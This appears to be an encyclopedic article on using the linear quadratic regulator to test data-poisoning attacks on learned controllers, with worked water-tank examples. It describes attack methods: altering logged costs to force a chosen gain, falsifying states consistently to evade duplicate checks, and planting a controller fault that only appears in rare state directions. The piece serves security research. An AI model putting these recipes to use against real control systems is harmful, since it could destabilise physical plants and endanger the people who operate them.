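# The Linear Quadratic Regulator as a Test Case for Data Poisoning of Learned Controllers

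## Linear quadratic control and learning it from data

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a feedback controller for a system whose next state depends linearly on its present state and the controller's input, and whose cost is quadratic in both. It solves a basic problem of control theory, one of the few whose best policy has an exact, computable form. Engineers who do not know the system in advance can learn the regulator from recorded data. An attacker who alters that data can cause them to learn a worse controller, or one the attacker has chosen. Security researchers often use the LQR to study this kind of attack, called data poisoning.

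### Dynamics, cost and the Riccati equation

Take a water tank that should stay at a set level. The state x is the distance of the water from that level, in centimetres. The input u is what a pump adds during one time step, also in centimetres of level, and a negative u means that the pump draws water out. A tank without leaks keeps its level while the pump is off, so x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). Two tanks with a pipe between them would need a state of two numbers. In general the state is a vector of n numbers, the input is a vector of m numbers, and the dynamics are

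x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise.

The matrix A describes how the system moves without input, and B describes the effect of the input. The cost of each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the designer chooses Q to weight deviations and R to weight effort. For the tank, with both weights at 1, the cost is x² + u². A level 2 cm off target then adds four times as much cost as a level 1 cm off, and pumping adds to the cost too. The regulator chooses inputs to minimize the sum of these costs over all future steps. Under persistent noise that sum grows without limit, so the usual objective is the average cost per step, which has the same optimal gain.

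The solution rests on a guess that turns out to be right: the lowest achievable cost from state x, without noise, is itself quadratic, xᵀXx for some matrix X (many papers write P). A controller at x should then pick the u that minimises the cost of this step plus the lowest cost from wherever the system lands:

xᵀQx + uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀX(Ax + Bu).

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives a linear rule, u = Kx, with the gain

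K = −(R + BᵀXB)⁻¹BᵀXA.

Substituting this u back must reproduce xᵀXx, and that requirement is the Riccati equation:

X = AᵀXA − AᵀXB(R + BᵀXB)⁻¹BᵀXA + Q.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) gives the solution in this form. It assumes that Q and R are positive definite, so the objective penalizes every deviation and every input. A simple way to solve the equation is to start from X = Q and repeatedly substitute the current X into the right-hand side until X converges.

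With the controller switched on, the system is called the closed loop and follows x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t) + noise. It is stable when every eigenvalue of A + BK has magnitude less than 1. Mania and colleagues point out that a fixed gain has a finite cost exactly when its closed loop is stable.

The Riccati equation can have more than one solution, and software has to return the right one. van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) set out the conditions in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*. If some gain stabilises the system (the pair A, B is then "stabilisable"), the equation has a largest symmetric solution. That solution yields the optimal gain and a stable closed loop if Q penalises every motion under A that neither grows nor dies away, as a positive definite Q always does.

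### The tank worked by hand

With A = B = Q = R = 1 the Riccati equation reads X = X − X²/(1 + X) + 1. The X on each side cancels, which leaves

X² = X + 1.

The larger root is X = 1.618. The gain is K = −X/(1 + X) = −0.618, so the controller is u = −0.618x and the closed loop multiplies the state by 1 − 0.618 = 0.382 at each step. A tank level that starts 10 cm too high is 3.82 cm too high after one step, then 1.46 cm, then 0.56 cm, and the total cost is 1.618 × 10² = 161.8. The iterative method converges quickly, producing 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and 1.618 from a starting value of X = 1.

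The equation's smaller root, X = −0.618, gives a gain of +1.618 and a closed loop of 2.618. With this gain, the pump adds water when the tank is already too full. The tank is stable exactly when the gain is between −2 and 0.

### Discounting

Papers from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, usually count a cost τ steps ahead at only γ^τ of its size, with a discount factor γ below 1. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use this version, for which

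K = −γ(R + γBᵀXB)⁻¹BᵀXA,

X = γAᵀXA − γ²AᵀXB(R + γBᵀXB)⁻¹BᵀXA + Q.

Setting γ = 1 gives the earlier formulas. For the tank with γ = 0.9, the equation becomes 0.9X² − 0.8X − 1 = 0, so X = 1.588, the gain is −0.588 and the closed loop is 0.412. The controller pumps a little less than with γ = 1 because later deviations have a little less weight.

Discounting also weakens the stability guarantee, so an unstable controller is not necessarily evidence of an attack. The discounted optimum only ensures that the eigenvalues of A + BK are smaller in magnitude than 1/√γ. For the system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with unit weights and no discounting, the optimal gain is −1.618 and the closed-loop eigenvalue is 0.382. With γ = 0.2, the optimal gain is −0.618 and the closed-loop eigenvalue is 1.382, so the state grows by 38% per step even though the controller is correct. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 1.054, which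 still allows the state to grow, but much more slowly.

Two details matter for reproducing the numbers in Ma and colleagues. Their policy has the form u = Kx + k, with a constant offset k because their cost includes a linear term in the state. Their printed cost also has a factor of one half on the state term but not on the input term. The formulas above assume the same factor on both terms, so using them with the printed cost requires replacing R with 2R.

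### Learning the gain from records

Suppose now that nobody knows A and B. The oldest remedy is to estimate them. An engineer feeds the system varied inputs and records the states that follow. Stack each state and the input applied to it as a column of a matrix D, and put the states that came next, in the same order, in a matrix S. Least squares then chooses the model whose predictions miss S by the smallest total squared error:

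[Â B̂] = S Dᵀ(D Dᵀ)⁻¹.

The engineer solves the Riccati equation using the estimates  and B̂ and installs the resulting gain. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, because the design treats the estimates as certain, and indirect, because it computes the gain from an estimated model. Most of the control literature takes the cost matrices Q and R as known, but Ma and colleagues study a learner that also fits them, using recorded rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

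For the tank, two noise-free transitions can be enough to find A and B. If the tank starts at the set level, 0, and the pump adds 1, the level rises to 1, so B = 1. If the pump then removes 1, the level returns to 0, so A − B = 0 and A = 1.

Ignoring the uncertainty of an estimate works well when the error is small but is reckless when it is large. Mania and colleagues proved that once the error ε in A and B is small enough, the excess cost (the learned controller's true running cost minus the optimal one) is at most a constant times ε². In the tank example, taking A to be 1.1 instead of 1 raises the true running cost by 1.3%, and taking it to be 1.2 raises the cost by 5.2%, about four times as much for twice the error. An estimate of 3 produces the gain −2.70 and a closed loop of −1.70, which makes the cost infinite. The constant in the theorem depends on the system and can be large. Mania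 and colleagues also compare their bound with one for an earlier robust controller, which allows for model error in its design. That controller's excess cost shrinks only in proportion to ε, but it tolerates larger errors before stability is in doubt.

Direct data-driven control skips the explicit model. If the columns of D are varied enough, then for any gain K there is a matrix G that mixes the recorded columns so that

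D G = [I; K] (the identity matrix stacked on K).

In noise-free data, the same mixture of the next states gives the closed loop, S G = A + BK. An optimiser can therefore search over G and evaluate each candidate controller from the recordings alone. A change of variables turns this search into a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. For the tank's two transitions, G has the entries 1 + K and 1, and S G is 1 + K, which matches A + BK.

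The direct method and model fitting are more alike than their names suggest. With noise, many matrices G fit the same K, and the program may choose one that exploits the noise. In *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design*, Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis (2021) start from certainty equivalence written as a bilevel problem, which is an optimisation problem with another one, here the least-squares fit, inside its constraints. They prove that the direct program has the same solution once a constraint confines G to the combinations that least squares would use. A sufficiently heavy penalty has the same effect as the constraint, while a lighter one gives a method between the direct and certainty-equivalence approaches. A poisoning result for one kind of learner may therefore apply to the other without change, but only if the direct method includes the constraint or an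 equivalent penalty.

Policy gradient methods, a third family, start from some gain, estimate how the cost changes with the gain, and adjust the gain to lower the cost, without forming a model or solving a program of this kind. In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved that this reaches the optimal gain if the starting gain already stabilises the system, even though the cost is not convex in K. Convexity fails because, in systems with three or more states, the average of two gains with finite cost can have infinite cost. They write the controller as u = −Kx, so their gains have the opposite sign to those used here.

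### What the data must contain

These estimates all depend on the inputs having varied the system's state. On its own, the tank's first transition, in which the level was 0, the pump added 1 and the level became 1, fixes B = 1 but leaves A undetermined, since A was multiplied by zero. Van Waarde and colleagues use the same transition to show that such data can be insufficient for choosing a stabilising gain. If A is 1, a stabilising gain must lie between −2 and 0; if A is −1, it must lie between 0 and 2. No single gain stabilises both systems, and the data are consistent with both.

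Data recorded while a controller is running can also fail to determine A and B, for a less obvious reason. Suppose the tank ran for a month under u = −0.618x without noise. Every column of D is then a multiple of every other, so the data establish only that A − 0.618B = 0.382. A model with A = 0.382 and B = 0, in which the pump has no effect, fits as well as the true one. Experimenters therefore add random variation to the input while they collect data.

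The exact requirement is that D have rank n + m, meaning that its columns span every combination of state and input. The experimenter chooses the inputs but not the states, so it is useful to have a condition on the inputs alone, such as persistent excitation. Stacking each run of ℓ consecutive inputs into a column, with each run starting one step after the last, gives a matrix. The input is persistently exciting of order ℓ if this matrix has full row rank. The fundamental lemma of Willems and co-workers guarantees the rank of D in noise-free data when the system is controllable (some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other) and the input is persistently exciting of order n + 1. An input of order ℓ needs at least (m + 1)ℓ − 1 time steps, as *Data-driven Linear Quadratic Regulation via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) notes. For a system with four states and one input, the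 lemma requires order five and thus at least nine time steps.

By this count the tank needs three steps, although two were enough above. The third step removes the dependence on the starting level. If the tank starts at −0.5, the same two inputs, +1 and −1, take the level to 0.5 and back to −0.5. The two columns of D are then multiples of each other, so the data do not determine A and B.

Data need not determine the whole model to yield a stabilising gain. In *Data informativity*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019) proved that some records fit infinitely many systems and are still enough to find a gain that stabilises all of them. In the 2023 article, van Waarde and colleagues give an unstable system with two states in which two transitions determine the only gain that is certain to work, though A and B stay unknown. By contrast, they show that with noise-free data a learner can be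 sure of the optimal gain only if the data identify A and B uniquely. The single exception is a degenerate case in which the system is stable, its uncontrolled motion adds no cost after the first step, and the best input is zero.

Even when the matrix D has full rank, it can be so close to losing it that small errors in the records become large errors in the model. Zhang, Wang and Jungers (2026), in *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control*, address this with ridge regression, which adds a small multiple of the identity to D Dᵀ before inverting it. They prove that the direct and indirect versions of their method give the same controller. The method returns an answer even when the rank condition fails, but that answer may be unreliable. From the tank's single transition, ridge regression returns A = 0, because it keeps coefficients small where the data don't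 determine them. The best gain for that model is zero, so the pump stays off and the real tank never returns to its level.

### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the training data before or during learning so that the learner adopts a policy it would not have adopted from the true data. The attacker may change only the recorded rewards or costs (reward poisoning), or may change the recorded states and thereby the learner's estimate of the dynamics (state poisoning). Studies differ in the attacker's goal and in how much the attacker may change.

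Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, describe an attack on the data used to design a controller. An engineer runs an experiment on the plant and stores the inputs and states. The attacker alters the stored states, and the engineer, unaware of the change, computes a gain from the altered file and installs it. In their setting, the attacker never touches the plant, its sensors or its pumps while the controller is running.

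An attack on a controller already in use instead falsifies the policy's inputs and leaves the policy itself unchanged. Control engineers study this as false data injection. Ma and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which an attacker alters pixels on the screen of the video game Pong so that a trained agent moves down rather than up.

Suppose an attacker adds 1 cm to every reading from the tank's level sensor while the correct controller runs. The closed-loop factor is still 0.382, so the water settles 1 cm below its set level and returns to it once the readings are correct again. Now suppose the attacker instead altered last month's data file, and the learner computed a gain of +0.1 from it. The closed-loop factor is then 1.1, so any deviation from the set level grows by 10% at each step, even though every sensor reading is now correct.

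## Why poisoning attacks are tested on this problem

The altered data file gave the tank a gain of +0.1, and the damage was easy to judge because the correct gain, −0.618, was known. Most learning problems have no known correct answer to compare against. If a robot trained on suspect data walks badly, the cause may be an attack, a weak algorithm, an unlucky training run or a bug. Researchers in learned control adopted the LQR as a test problem largely to reduce this doubt, and security researchers took it from them.

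### The case for a simple baseline

In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) complained that learned control had "no clean baselines". Nobody knew how good a controller a given amount of data should produce, so researchers compared algorithms case by case and struggled to tell a poor algorithm from a software bug or a mechanical flaw. For the LQR, the Riccati equation gives the lowest achievable cost, and Dean and colleagues measure every learner against that cost.

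They then ask how much data a learner needs, which is what "sample complexity" means. Even without noise, the rank condition on the data requires at least n + m transitions. For a system with four states and two inputs, that means six transitions to determine the 24 entries of A and B. To handle noise, Dean and colleagues analyse N separate experiments that start from rest and use random inputs, and they keep only the last transition of each so that the records are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the errors in A and B are then at most a constant times

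√((n + 2m) log(36/δ) / N).

The constant for A is smaller when the inputs and the noise move every part of the state strongly.

Quadrupling the number of experiments therefore halves the bound on the error. Once the error is small enough for the result of Mania and colleagues to apply, quadrupling also cuts the bound on the excess cost to a quarter. Before introducing an attacker, a tester can check that the excess cost shrinks as clean records accumulate. If it doesn't, the experiment itself probably has a fault. The constants are less useful than the rate. For four states, two inputs and 95% certainty, the theorem requires at least 119 experiments, and Dean and colleagues warn that the constants in such bounds often do not match practice.

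Recht (2018) makes the general argument for the LQR as a benchmark in his survey *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*. He proposes comparing methods on the simplest nontrivial problem, because a complicated method that fails on a simple problem usually has a flaw. He defends the assumption of linear dynamics on the grounds that many systems are close to linear over their operating range, and that engineers work hard to make them so. He defends the quadratic cost on the grounds that the designer chooses the cost function, and may as well choose one that is easy to minimise.

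Recht also remarks that certainty-equivalent control seems to work quite well in industry. He gives no figures, so this is weak evidence of how many working controllers get their gains from data this way.

A tester can also set the problem's difficulty. In Recht's easy example, a force must bring a unit mass to rest at a chosen point. A single run of ten time steps was enough to estimate A and B to three digits, and certainty equivalence then gave a nearly optimal controller. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples.

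His hard example is an idealised data centre with three heat sources. Without cooling, each source drifts 1% further from its target temperature at every step, and it also passes some heat to its neighbours. The cost function weights cooling effort 1,000 times as heavily as temperature deviations. Certainty equivalence often failed to stabilise this system, and a single source shows how that can happen. Its true factor is 1.01 and its optimal gain is −0.042. If a learner estimates the factor as 0.95, the source appears to return to its target without cooling, so the learner chooses a gain of −0.009. The closed-loop factor is then 1.001, and the temperature moves ever further from its target. This 6% error makes the cost infinite, whereas a 20% error in A raised the cost by only about 5% for the tank. An attack that does severe damage on the heat source could therefore have little effect on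 the tank, so a reported success rate means little without knowing which system was tested.

*Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) studies how quickly reinforcement learning can learn the regulator from data. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) studies the same question without the stabilising initial gain that the theorem of Fazel and colleagues requires.

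### Small tables and simulated robots

The usual simpler alternative to the LQR is a tabular problem, which has finitely many states and actions. Ma and colleagues use one with two states, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for staying where it is and 0 for moving. Value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, finds the best policy here too, so a known optimum doesn't by itself set the LQR apart.

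Tabular problems are well suited to studying attacks on particular decisions. The attacker can choose any action for any state, and Ma and colleagues prove that altering the rewards can always make the learner adopt that choice, whereas an LQR learner can only adopt certain linear policies. But instability can't arise in a finite tabular problem. The rewards are bounded, so even the worst policy has a finite discounted cost, while a bad gain can make the state of a linear system grow without bound.

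Tables are also a clumsy way to represent continuous quantities. Dividing the tank's range into 101 levels and allowing 21 pump settings gives 2,121 state-action pairs, and the tabular learner of Ma and colleagues needs at least one record of every pair. The LQR learner needed two transitions. An attacker who alters one reward in a table changes only the estimated reward for that pair. In the LQR, all the records determine the same few matrices, so one altered record can shift the policy in every state, but every unaltered record dilutes its effect.

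Simulated robots trained with deep reinforcement learning are at the other extreme, and their policy is typically a neural network. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) assembled a suite of such tasks in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* because the lack of a common benchmark made progress hard to measure. The tasks range from swinging up a pole on a cart to moving a three-dimensional humanoid, and some of them hide part of the state from the agent. A legged robot's dynamics change whenever a foot touches the ground, so no single pair of matrices A and B can describe them. Testers need problems of this kind to find out whether an attack works on a neural network.

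Results on simulated robots are hard to interpret. Recht and two colleagues trained linear policies for a standard set of walking robots, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. They used random search, which perturbs the policy's coefficients and moves them in directions that raise the reward. With a few enhancements, this simple method matched the best results on all the tasks. Recht concluded that the tasks were easier than people had believed and that a small set of benchmarks encourages overfitting. On the humanoid, learning was slow in almost a quarter of 100 runs, even with settings the researchers thought were good.

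If a learner trained on clean data fails in a quarter of its runs, it will fail at least five times in ten about 8% of the time, so five failures in ten poisoned runs are weak evidence that the attack had an effect. A certainty-equivalent LQR learner always computes the same gain from the same data file. The tester still has to repeat the experiment with fresh noise, but can attribute any difference between the gains computed from the clean and poisoned versions of a file to the alteration.

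### How security research took it up

According to Ma and colleagues, research on data poisoning before 2019 had dealt with supervised learning and with bandits, where a learner chooses repeatedly and each action earns a reward but does not change the situation that follows. They extended it to two standard victims, a tabular learner from reinforcement learning and an LQR learner from control. The LQR learner collected its data and fitted its model as in Dean and colleagues. The attack altered only the recorded rewards.

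Two other papers from 2019 also connected control theory with attacks on learning, but they used control theory to help the attacker. Xiaojin Zhu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison co-wrote all three papers, so one group contributed a good deal to this early exchange between the fields.

### The regulator in the attacker's hands

*Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) studies an attack on a forecaster that predicts the next value of a series from a weighted sum of recent values. The attacker nudges the environment so that the forecasts follow a chosen sequence of targets. It minimizes the squared gap between forecast and target plus a multiple of the squared nudge. If the environment is linear, choosing the nudges is an LQR problem with a target that changes over time, and the attacker can compute the best policy exactly by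 working backwards from the last step.

In the tank example, suppose the forecaster predicts that tomorrow's level will equal today's, and an attacker with a hidden pump wants the forecast to be 10 cm. With equal weights and a long attack, the attacker's best rule is to add u = −0.618(x − 10), which applies the familiar gain to the distance from the attacker's target. If the level starts at 0, the attacker adds 6.18 cm and then 2.36 cm, and the forecast rises to 6.18 cm and then 8.54 cm.

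For a nonlinear environment, Chen and Zhu's attacker approximates the dynamics as linear around a trial sequence of nudges, solves the resulting LQR problem to improve the sequence, and repeats. The attacker carries out only the first nudge before planning again from the new state, a procedure called model predictive control. The forecaster's coefficients stay fixed, so this is not data poisoning. The exact solution in the linear case is still useful to a defender because no attacker with the same knowledge and objective can do better on average.

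Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat data poisoning as a control problem. The victim updates its model after each new data point, and the attacker can alter the point first. The state includes the victim's current parameters, the input is the altered point, and the update rule supplies the dynamics. The LQR does not apply because the update is nonlinear in every case they consider practical, even for plain gradient descent. Their attacker therefore plans with a numerical optimiser or deep reinforcement learning.

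They also had to construct a benchmark, an imaginary attacker who knows all the future data. On a synthetic clustering task, this attacker's cost was 1,256, and the two realistic planners came close with 1,265 and 1,267. A greedy attacker, who minimised only the immediate cost, reached 3,372, against 3,643 with no attack. The comparison is persuasive, but the benchmark comes from a numerical solver on a nonconvex problem, so it lacks the guarantee of optimality that the Riccati equation provides. On three of ten real data sets, limits on computing time cut the optimiser's look-ahead from 80 steps to 20, and it did worse than the attacker trained with deep reinforcement learning.

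### What a closed form can hide

The exact solution that makes the LQR attractive is also the best reason to distrust it. Suppose an attacker wants the tank's learner to adopt a gain of −0.5. With A = B = 1, the gain formula and the Riccati equation reduce to

K(R + X) = −X and Q = −KX.

Once the attacker has fixed K, both equations are linear in Q, R and X. With R = 1 they give X = 1 and Q = 0.5, so the attacker only has to make the recorded costs fit half the original weight on the level. The same simplification works with matrices, and it helps Ma and colleagues turn a slightly stricter version of their attack into a convex problem, for which standard software finds the global optimum. A neural network trained by gradient descent has no such equations, so an attack that depends on them may not apply to it.

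Defences can exploit the problem in the same way. If most of the tank's records are clean, a record with a level of 2, a pump input of 1 and a next level of 5 is easy to detect, because the next level should be 3. In a walking robot, an equally large mismatch with a fitted model might only mean that a foot hit the ground. A defence based on such mismatches could therefore work perfectly on the LQR but raise constant false alarms on the robot. The LQR also makes the learner look better than it would on a nonlinear system, because the true system is among the linear models that least squares searches.

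Some attacks can hardly be tested on the LQR. Dean and colleagues point out that the problem is relatively easy for reinforcement learning because a learner can discover the dynamics from anywhere in the state space. An attack that keeps the learner away from a crucial region therefore has little effect. A linear policy also leaves little room for a backdoor, a planted reaction to one special situation. For example, if an attacker changes the pump's response to a 10 cm deviation by 1 cm, the response to a 1 cm deviation changes by 0.1 cm.

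The choice of learner can also hide an attack. Subtracting a constant from every reward makes no difference to the LQR learner of Ma and colleagues, because it fits a constant term that absorbs the change. But Recht calculates that subtracting one million from rewards between 0 and 1 would make a basic policy search a million times slower.

The usual reply is Recht's argument that a method that fails even on the LQR shouldn't be expected to work on harder problems. This is convincing for defences that are meant to be general, because many nonlinear systems are almost linear near their operating point, so such a defence will routinely be used on problems like the LQR. The reply is weaker for attacks, because a failed attack on the LQR is poor evidence that a more flexible learner is safe. The attack may have failed because the learner averages hundreds of records into a few parameters, or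 because the attacker's target policy isn't linear, and neither obstacle necessarily applies to a neural network.

Success on one LQR problem also does not show that a method will work on other problems, even other LQR problems. Recht tested least-squares policy iteration, which estimates long-run costs instead of the dynamics, on his two LQR examples, a unit mass and a data centre. On the unit mass, its results were indistinguishable from those of the optimal controller. On the data centre, it did worse than random search. He thinks this was probably because the method needs a stabilising controller at every iteration and a carefully tuned discount factor.

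## Setting up a poisoning test: learner, data and attacker

Besides choosing a system, a tester has to decide how the victim learns, where the cost function comes from, which fields of the data the attacker can alter, what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants, and how to measure the size of the alteration. Changing any one of these six settings can make a successful attack fail on the same system.

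### Which learner to attack

A certainty-equivalent learner is the easiest to diagnose because every change to the data affects the gain through the estimated matrices, so a tester can see which matrix changed and by how much. Ma and colleagues attack this kind of learner, as do King, Do and Chen (2023) in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*. The plant in the second study evolves in continuous time, so the learner fits a model of one sampling interval, converts it into a differential equation by taking a matrix logarithm, and then solves the continuous-time Riccati equation. The conversion requires sufficiently fast sampling, so a write-up should report the sampling interval.

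Direct data-driven methods suit a tester who wants to study controllers designed without a model. Digge and colleagues argue that fitting a model gives engineers a chance to notice inconsistent data, and that direct methods lose this safeguard. But a defender who has the data file can still fit a model as a check, whatever method computes the gain.

Some direct methods have no quadratic cost. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, mainly study virtual reference feedback tuning, in which the engineer specifies how the closed loop should respond to a reference signal. The method works out which reference would have produced the recorded output under that ideal response. It then uses least squares to fit a controller that reproduces the recorded inputs from the difference between this reference and the recorded output. A tester can measure how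 far the attacked loop is from the ideal response, but has no optimal cost from the Riccati equation to compare it with.

### Learners that keep updating

A batch learner computes its gain once. An online learner recomputes its gain as records arrive, and the current gain helps generate the next records, so altering a record affects both the estimate and the later data.

In the tank's two transitions, the level went from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Suppose an attacker changes the final 0 to 1 in the data. Least squares now gives A = 2 and B = 1, and the learner installs a gain of −1.618. The real closed-loop factor is −0.618, so the tank is stable but overshoots at every step, and under steady noise its running cost is 3.6 times the optimum. A batch learner keeps this gain until someone repeats the experiment.

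An online learner soon records new data that reduces the error. The next time the level is 1 cm too high, the pump removes 1.618 and the level falls to −0.618. Refitting to all three records gives A = 1.84 and B = 1.26, the gain moves to −1.19, and the running cost drops to 1.5 times the optimum. To keep the gain wrong, the attacker has to keep altering records. Early alterations have the most effect because there are fewer unaltered records to dilute them.

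The usual measure for an online learner is regret, the excess cost added up over all steps. Regret grows even without an attack, because the learner has to vary its inputs to learn. Input variation with variance s adds an amount proportional to s to the cost at each step. After t steps, the squared estimation error is of order 1/(st), and so is the excess cost it causes. Setting s = 1/√t makes both terms of order 1/√t, so their sum over T steps grows like √T. An attack that held the tank's gain at −1.618 would instead add 4.2 to the cost at every step, for noise of variance 1, or about 42,000 over 10,000 steps. Plotting regret against time with and without the attack would show whether the growth rate changes from √T to T, which is much stronger evidence of the attack's effect than a higher total at one moment.

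Online tests also have to state when the attacker can act. In Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's online setting, the attacker can alter only the newest data point. A more powerful attacker with access to the learner's database can rewrite old records before every refit, so clean records no longer reliably correct the estimate.

A test can be offline even when the attacker falsifies data in transit. In *Analysis and Mitigation of Data injection Attacks against Data-Driven Control* (Anand, 2025), the attacker falsifies sensor readings as they cross a network, but the operator collects a complete data set before computing the gain.

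### Learned and chosen costs

In ordinary LQR design, the engineer chooses Q and R and uses the data only to determine the dynamics, so altering the logged rewards has no effect on the controller. Reward poisoning can only affect a learner that estimates the cost from the rewards. Such a learner makes sense when the cost is something the operator measures, such as an energy bill.

If the tank's cost has only two unknown weights, its two transitions are enough to find them. The first starts at level 0 with a pump input of 1 and has a cost of 1, so R = 1. The second starts at level 1 with an input of −1 and has a cost of 2, so Q = 1. Changing the second logged cost from 2 to 1.5 halves the estimate of Q, which is enough to move the gain to −0.5, as in the earlier attack.

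Ma and colleagues' learner has more to estimate because its cost function includes a linear term and a constant. For their simulated vehicle, which has four states and two inputs, the cost has 18 unknown parameters. They also derive a rank condition for estimating the cost uniquely. It is separate from the condition for A and B, and data can satisfy one but not the other. Suppose the pump always adds or removes exactly 1 cm during the experiment. The levels can still determine A and B, but u² is 1 in every record, so the learner cannot separate the weight on effort from the constant. A tester whose learner estimates the cost should check both conditions on the clean data before poisoning it.

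### Which fields the attacker can alter

If the attacker can change only the rewards, the estimated dynamics stay the same, which makes the effect of the attack easy to isolate. Altering states is a more relevant test when the engineer chooses the cost. Digge and colleagues don't let the attacker change the inputs, because the engineer designed them and could notice a change by comparing the file with the original plan. Russo and Proutiere allow changes to both inputs and outputs, which suits a system whose actuator logs are as exposed as its sensor logs.

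Altering states can make the data inconsistent, because in a continuous recording each state appears twice, as the outcome of one transition and the start of the next. Suppose the pump applies +1, −1 and +1, so that the true levels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. An attacker who wants the learner to estimate A as −1 can add −2 times the starting level to each recorded outcome. This changes only the second transition, whose outcome becomes −2. But the third transition still starts at 0, so the file gives both −2 and 0 as the level at the same moment.

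Alternatively, the attacker can keep the data consistent by replacing the whole sequence with the levels that a tank with A = −1 would have produced, which are 0, 1, −2 and 3. The duplicate values then agree, but the levels become less plausible. If the pump keeps alternating, the false level reaches −10 after ten steps, while the real one stays between 0 and 1. Requiring consistency therefore stops a comparison of duplicates from detecting the attack, but it can make a limit on plausible levels more effective.

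Digge and colleagues construct both versions. They consider the inconsistent one realistic when the file holds separate one-step transitions, as in Dean and colleagues' data. A tester using one long recording should require consistency, because otherwise a defender can detect the attack by comparing neighbouring rows.

Altered states can also contradict the logged costs. If the attacker changes the tank's level from 1 to 2 in the transition with a logged cost of 2, the cost should now be 5. King and colleagues suggest either assuming that the learner already knows Q and R and ignores the logged costs, or letting the attacker recalculate those costs too. They take the first option to simplify their analysis.

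### What the attacker knows

A test of a defence should assume a well-informed attacker, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the information leaks. A demonstration of a vulnerability is more convincing the less the attacker needs to know. Anand gives the attacker the true A and B, conceding that this is hard to achieve in reality but justifying it as a worst-case analysis. This attacker sees the inputs but not the sensor readings. If the system is noise-free and the attacker knows the starting state, it can still calculate the later states from A, B and the inputs.

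In the other four studies, the attacker has the data but not the true model. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker also has full knowledge of the learning method and can therefore reproduce the learner's estimates exactly. If several models fit the data equally well, they assume the attacker knows which one the learner picks.

Digge and colleagues emphasise that their attacker knows neither A and B nor how the engineer computes the gain. Not knowing A and B is less of a restriction than it sounds, because the attacker has the noise-free file. Under the paper's assumptions about the inputs, this file is guaranteed to determine A and B, so anyone who has it could compute them by least squares. Not knowing the design method is the more meaningful restriction, and the tank example shows how much it limits the attacker.

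Their attack adds a number δ to every diagonal entry of the A that the data imply. They prove that |δ| must be at least 2 to destabilise the plant whichever stabilising gain the engineer picks. If the attacker knows that the tank's engineer will use the LQR with unit weights, any δ below −1 is enough, because the apparent A is then negative and the computed gain is positive, which destabilises the tank.

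### What counts as success

With a target policy, success is easy to verify, because the tester only has to compare two gains. The target has to be reachable, though. For the tank, a reward attacker who wants the gain K must make the learner estimate

Q = K²R/(1 + K),

and this is a valid weight only if K is greater than −1. The optimal gain is also never positive here, so the attacker can reach gains between −1 and 0. A gain of −1.5 is out of reach even though it stabilises the tank, and so is every gain that would make the level grow without bound. Instability is therefore the wrong goal for a reward attack on this learner. With discounting the conclusion can change, since even an honest discounted optimum may be unstable.

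Ma and colleagues avoid impossible targets by having the attacker solve an LQR problem with a cost function the attacker chooses, so the resulting policy is always optimal for some cost.

If the attacker's goal is to raise the cost, the tester has to specify which cost. For the LQR it should be the true running cost, which Anand compares with the optimum. In Russo and Proutiere's experiments, the attacker instead maximises the learner's fitting loss on the clean data. They warn that the closed loop may remain stable after such an attack. In their simulations, the loss also rose faster for a brief step input than for a random input, although they judged that a successful attack could do more damage with the random input.

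Studies also differ in how they define a successful destabilising attack. Anand's attacker picks one unstable gain and tries to make the operator's method return it. Digge and colleagues count an attack as effective only if every gain that stabilises the system implied by the altered data fails to stabilise the real one. The second definition is much stricter, since an attack can fail it even when most of the controllers that engineers would actually compute from the altered data destabilise the real system.

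A fault that stays hidden until triggered is the hardest goal to set on this problem, because a linear controller's response scales with the state. Such a fault can still go unnoticed if it affects only a direction that the state seldom takes. For example, two identical tanks might each have their own pump and have levels that normally rise and fall together. An altered controller applies the gain −0.618 to their average level and ignores the difference between them. It works perfectly until one tank alone is 10 cm too high. The controller then removes the average deviation, which leaves that tank 5 cm too high and the other 5 cm too low. Testing for such a fault requires starting the system in every direction of the state, because the fault may never show up in ordinary operating data.

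### Measuring the size of the change

Most budgets use a norm, a single number that measures the size of a list of changes. The 1-norm adds the absolute values, the 2-norm takes the square root of the summed squares, and the maximum norm takes the largest absolute value. The choice of norm affects which attack needs the smallest budget.

Suppose an attacker has to move an estimate by 6 units and can alter three records. Changing the first record by one unit moves the estimate by 2 units, and changing either of the others by one unit moves it by 1. All three attacks below achieve the goal.

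| Changes to the three records | 1-norm | 2-norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.45 | 2 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.60 | 1.5 |

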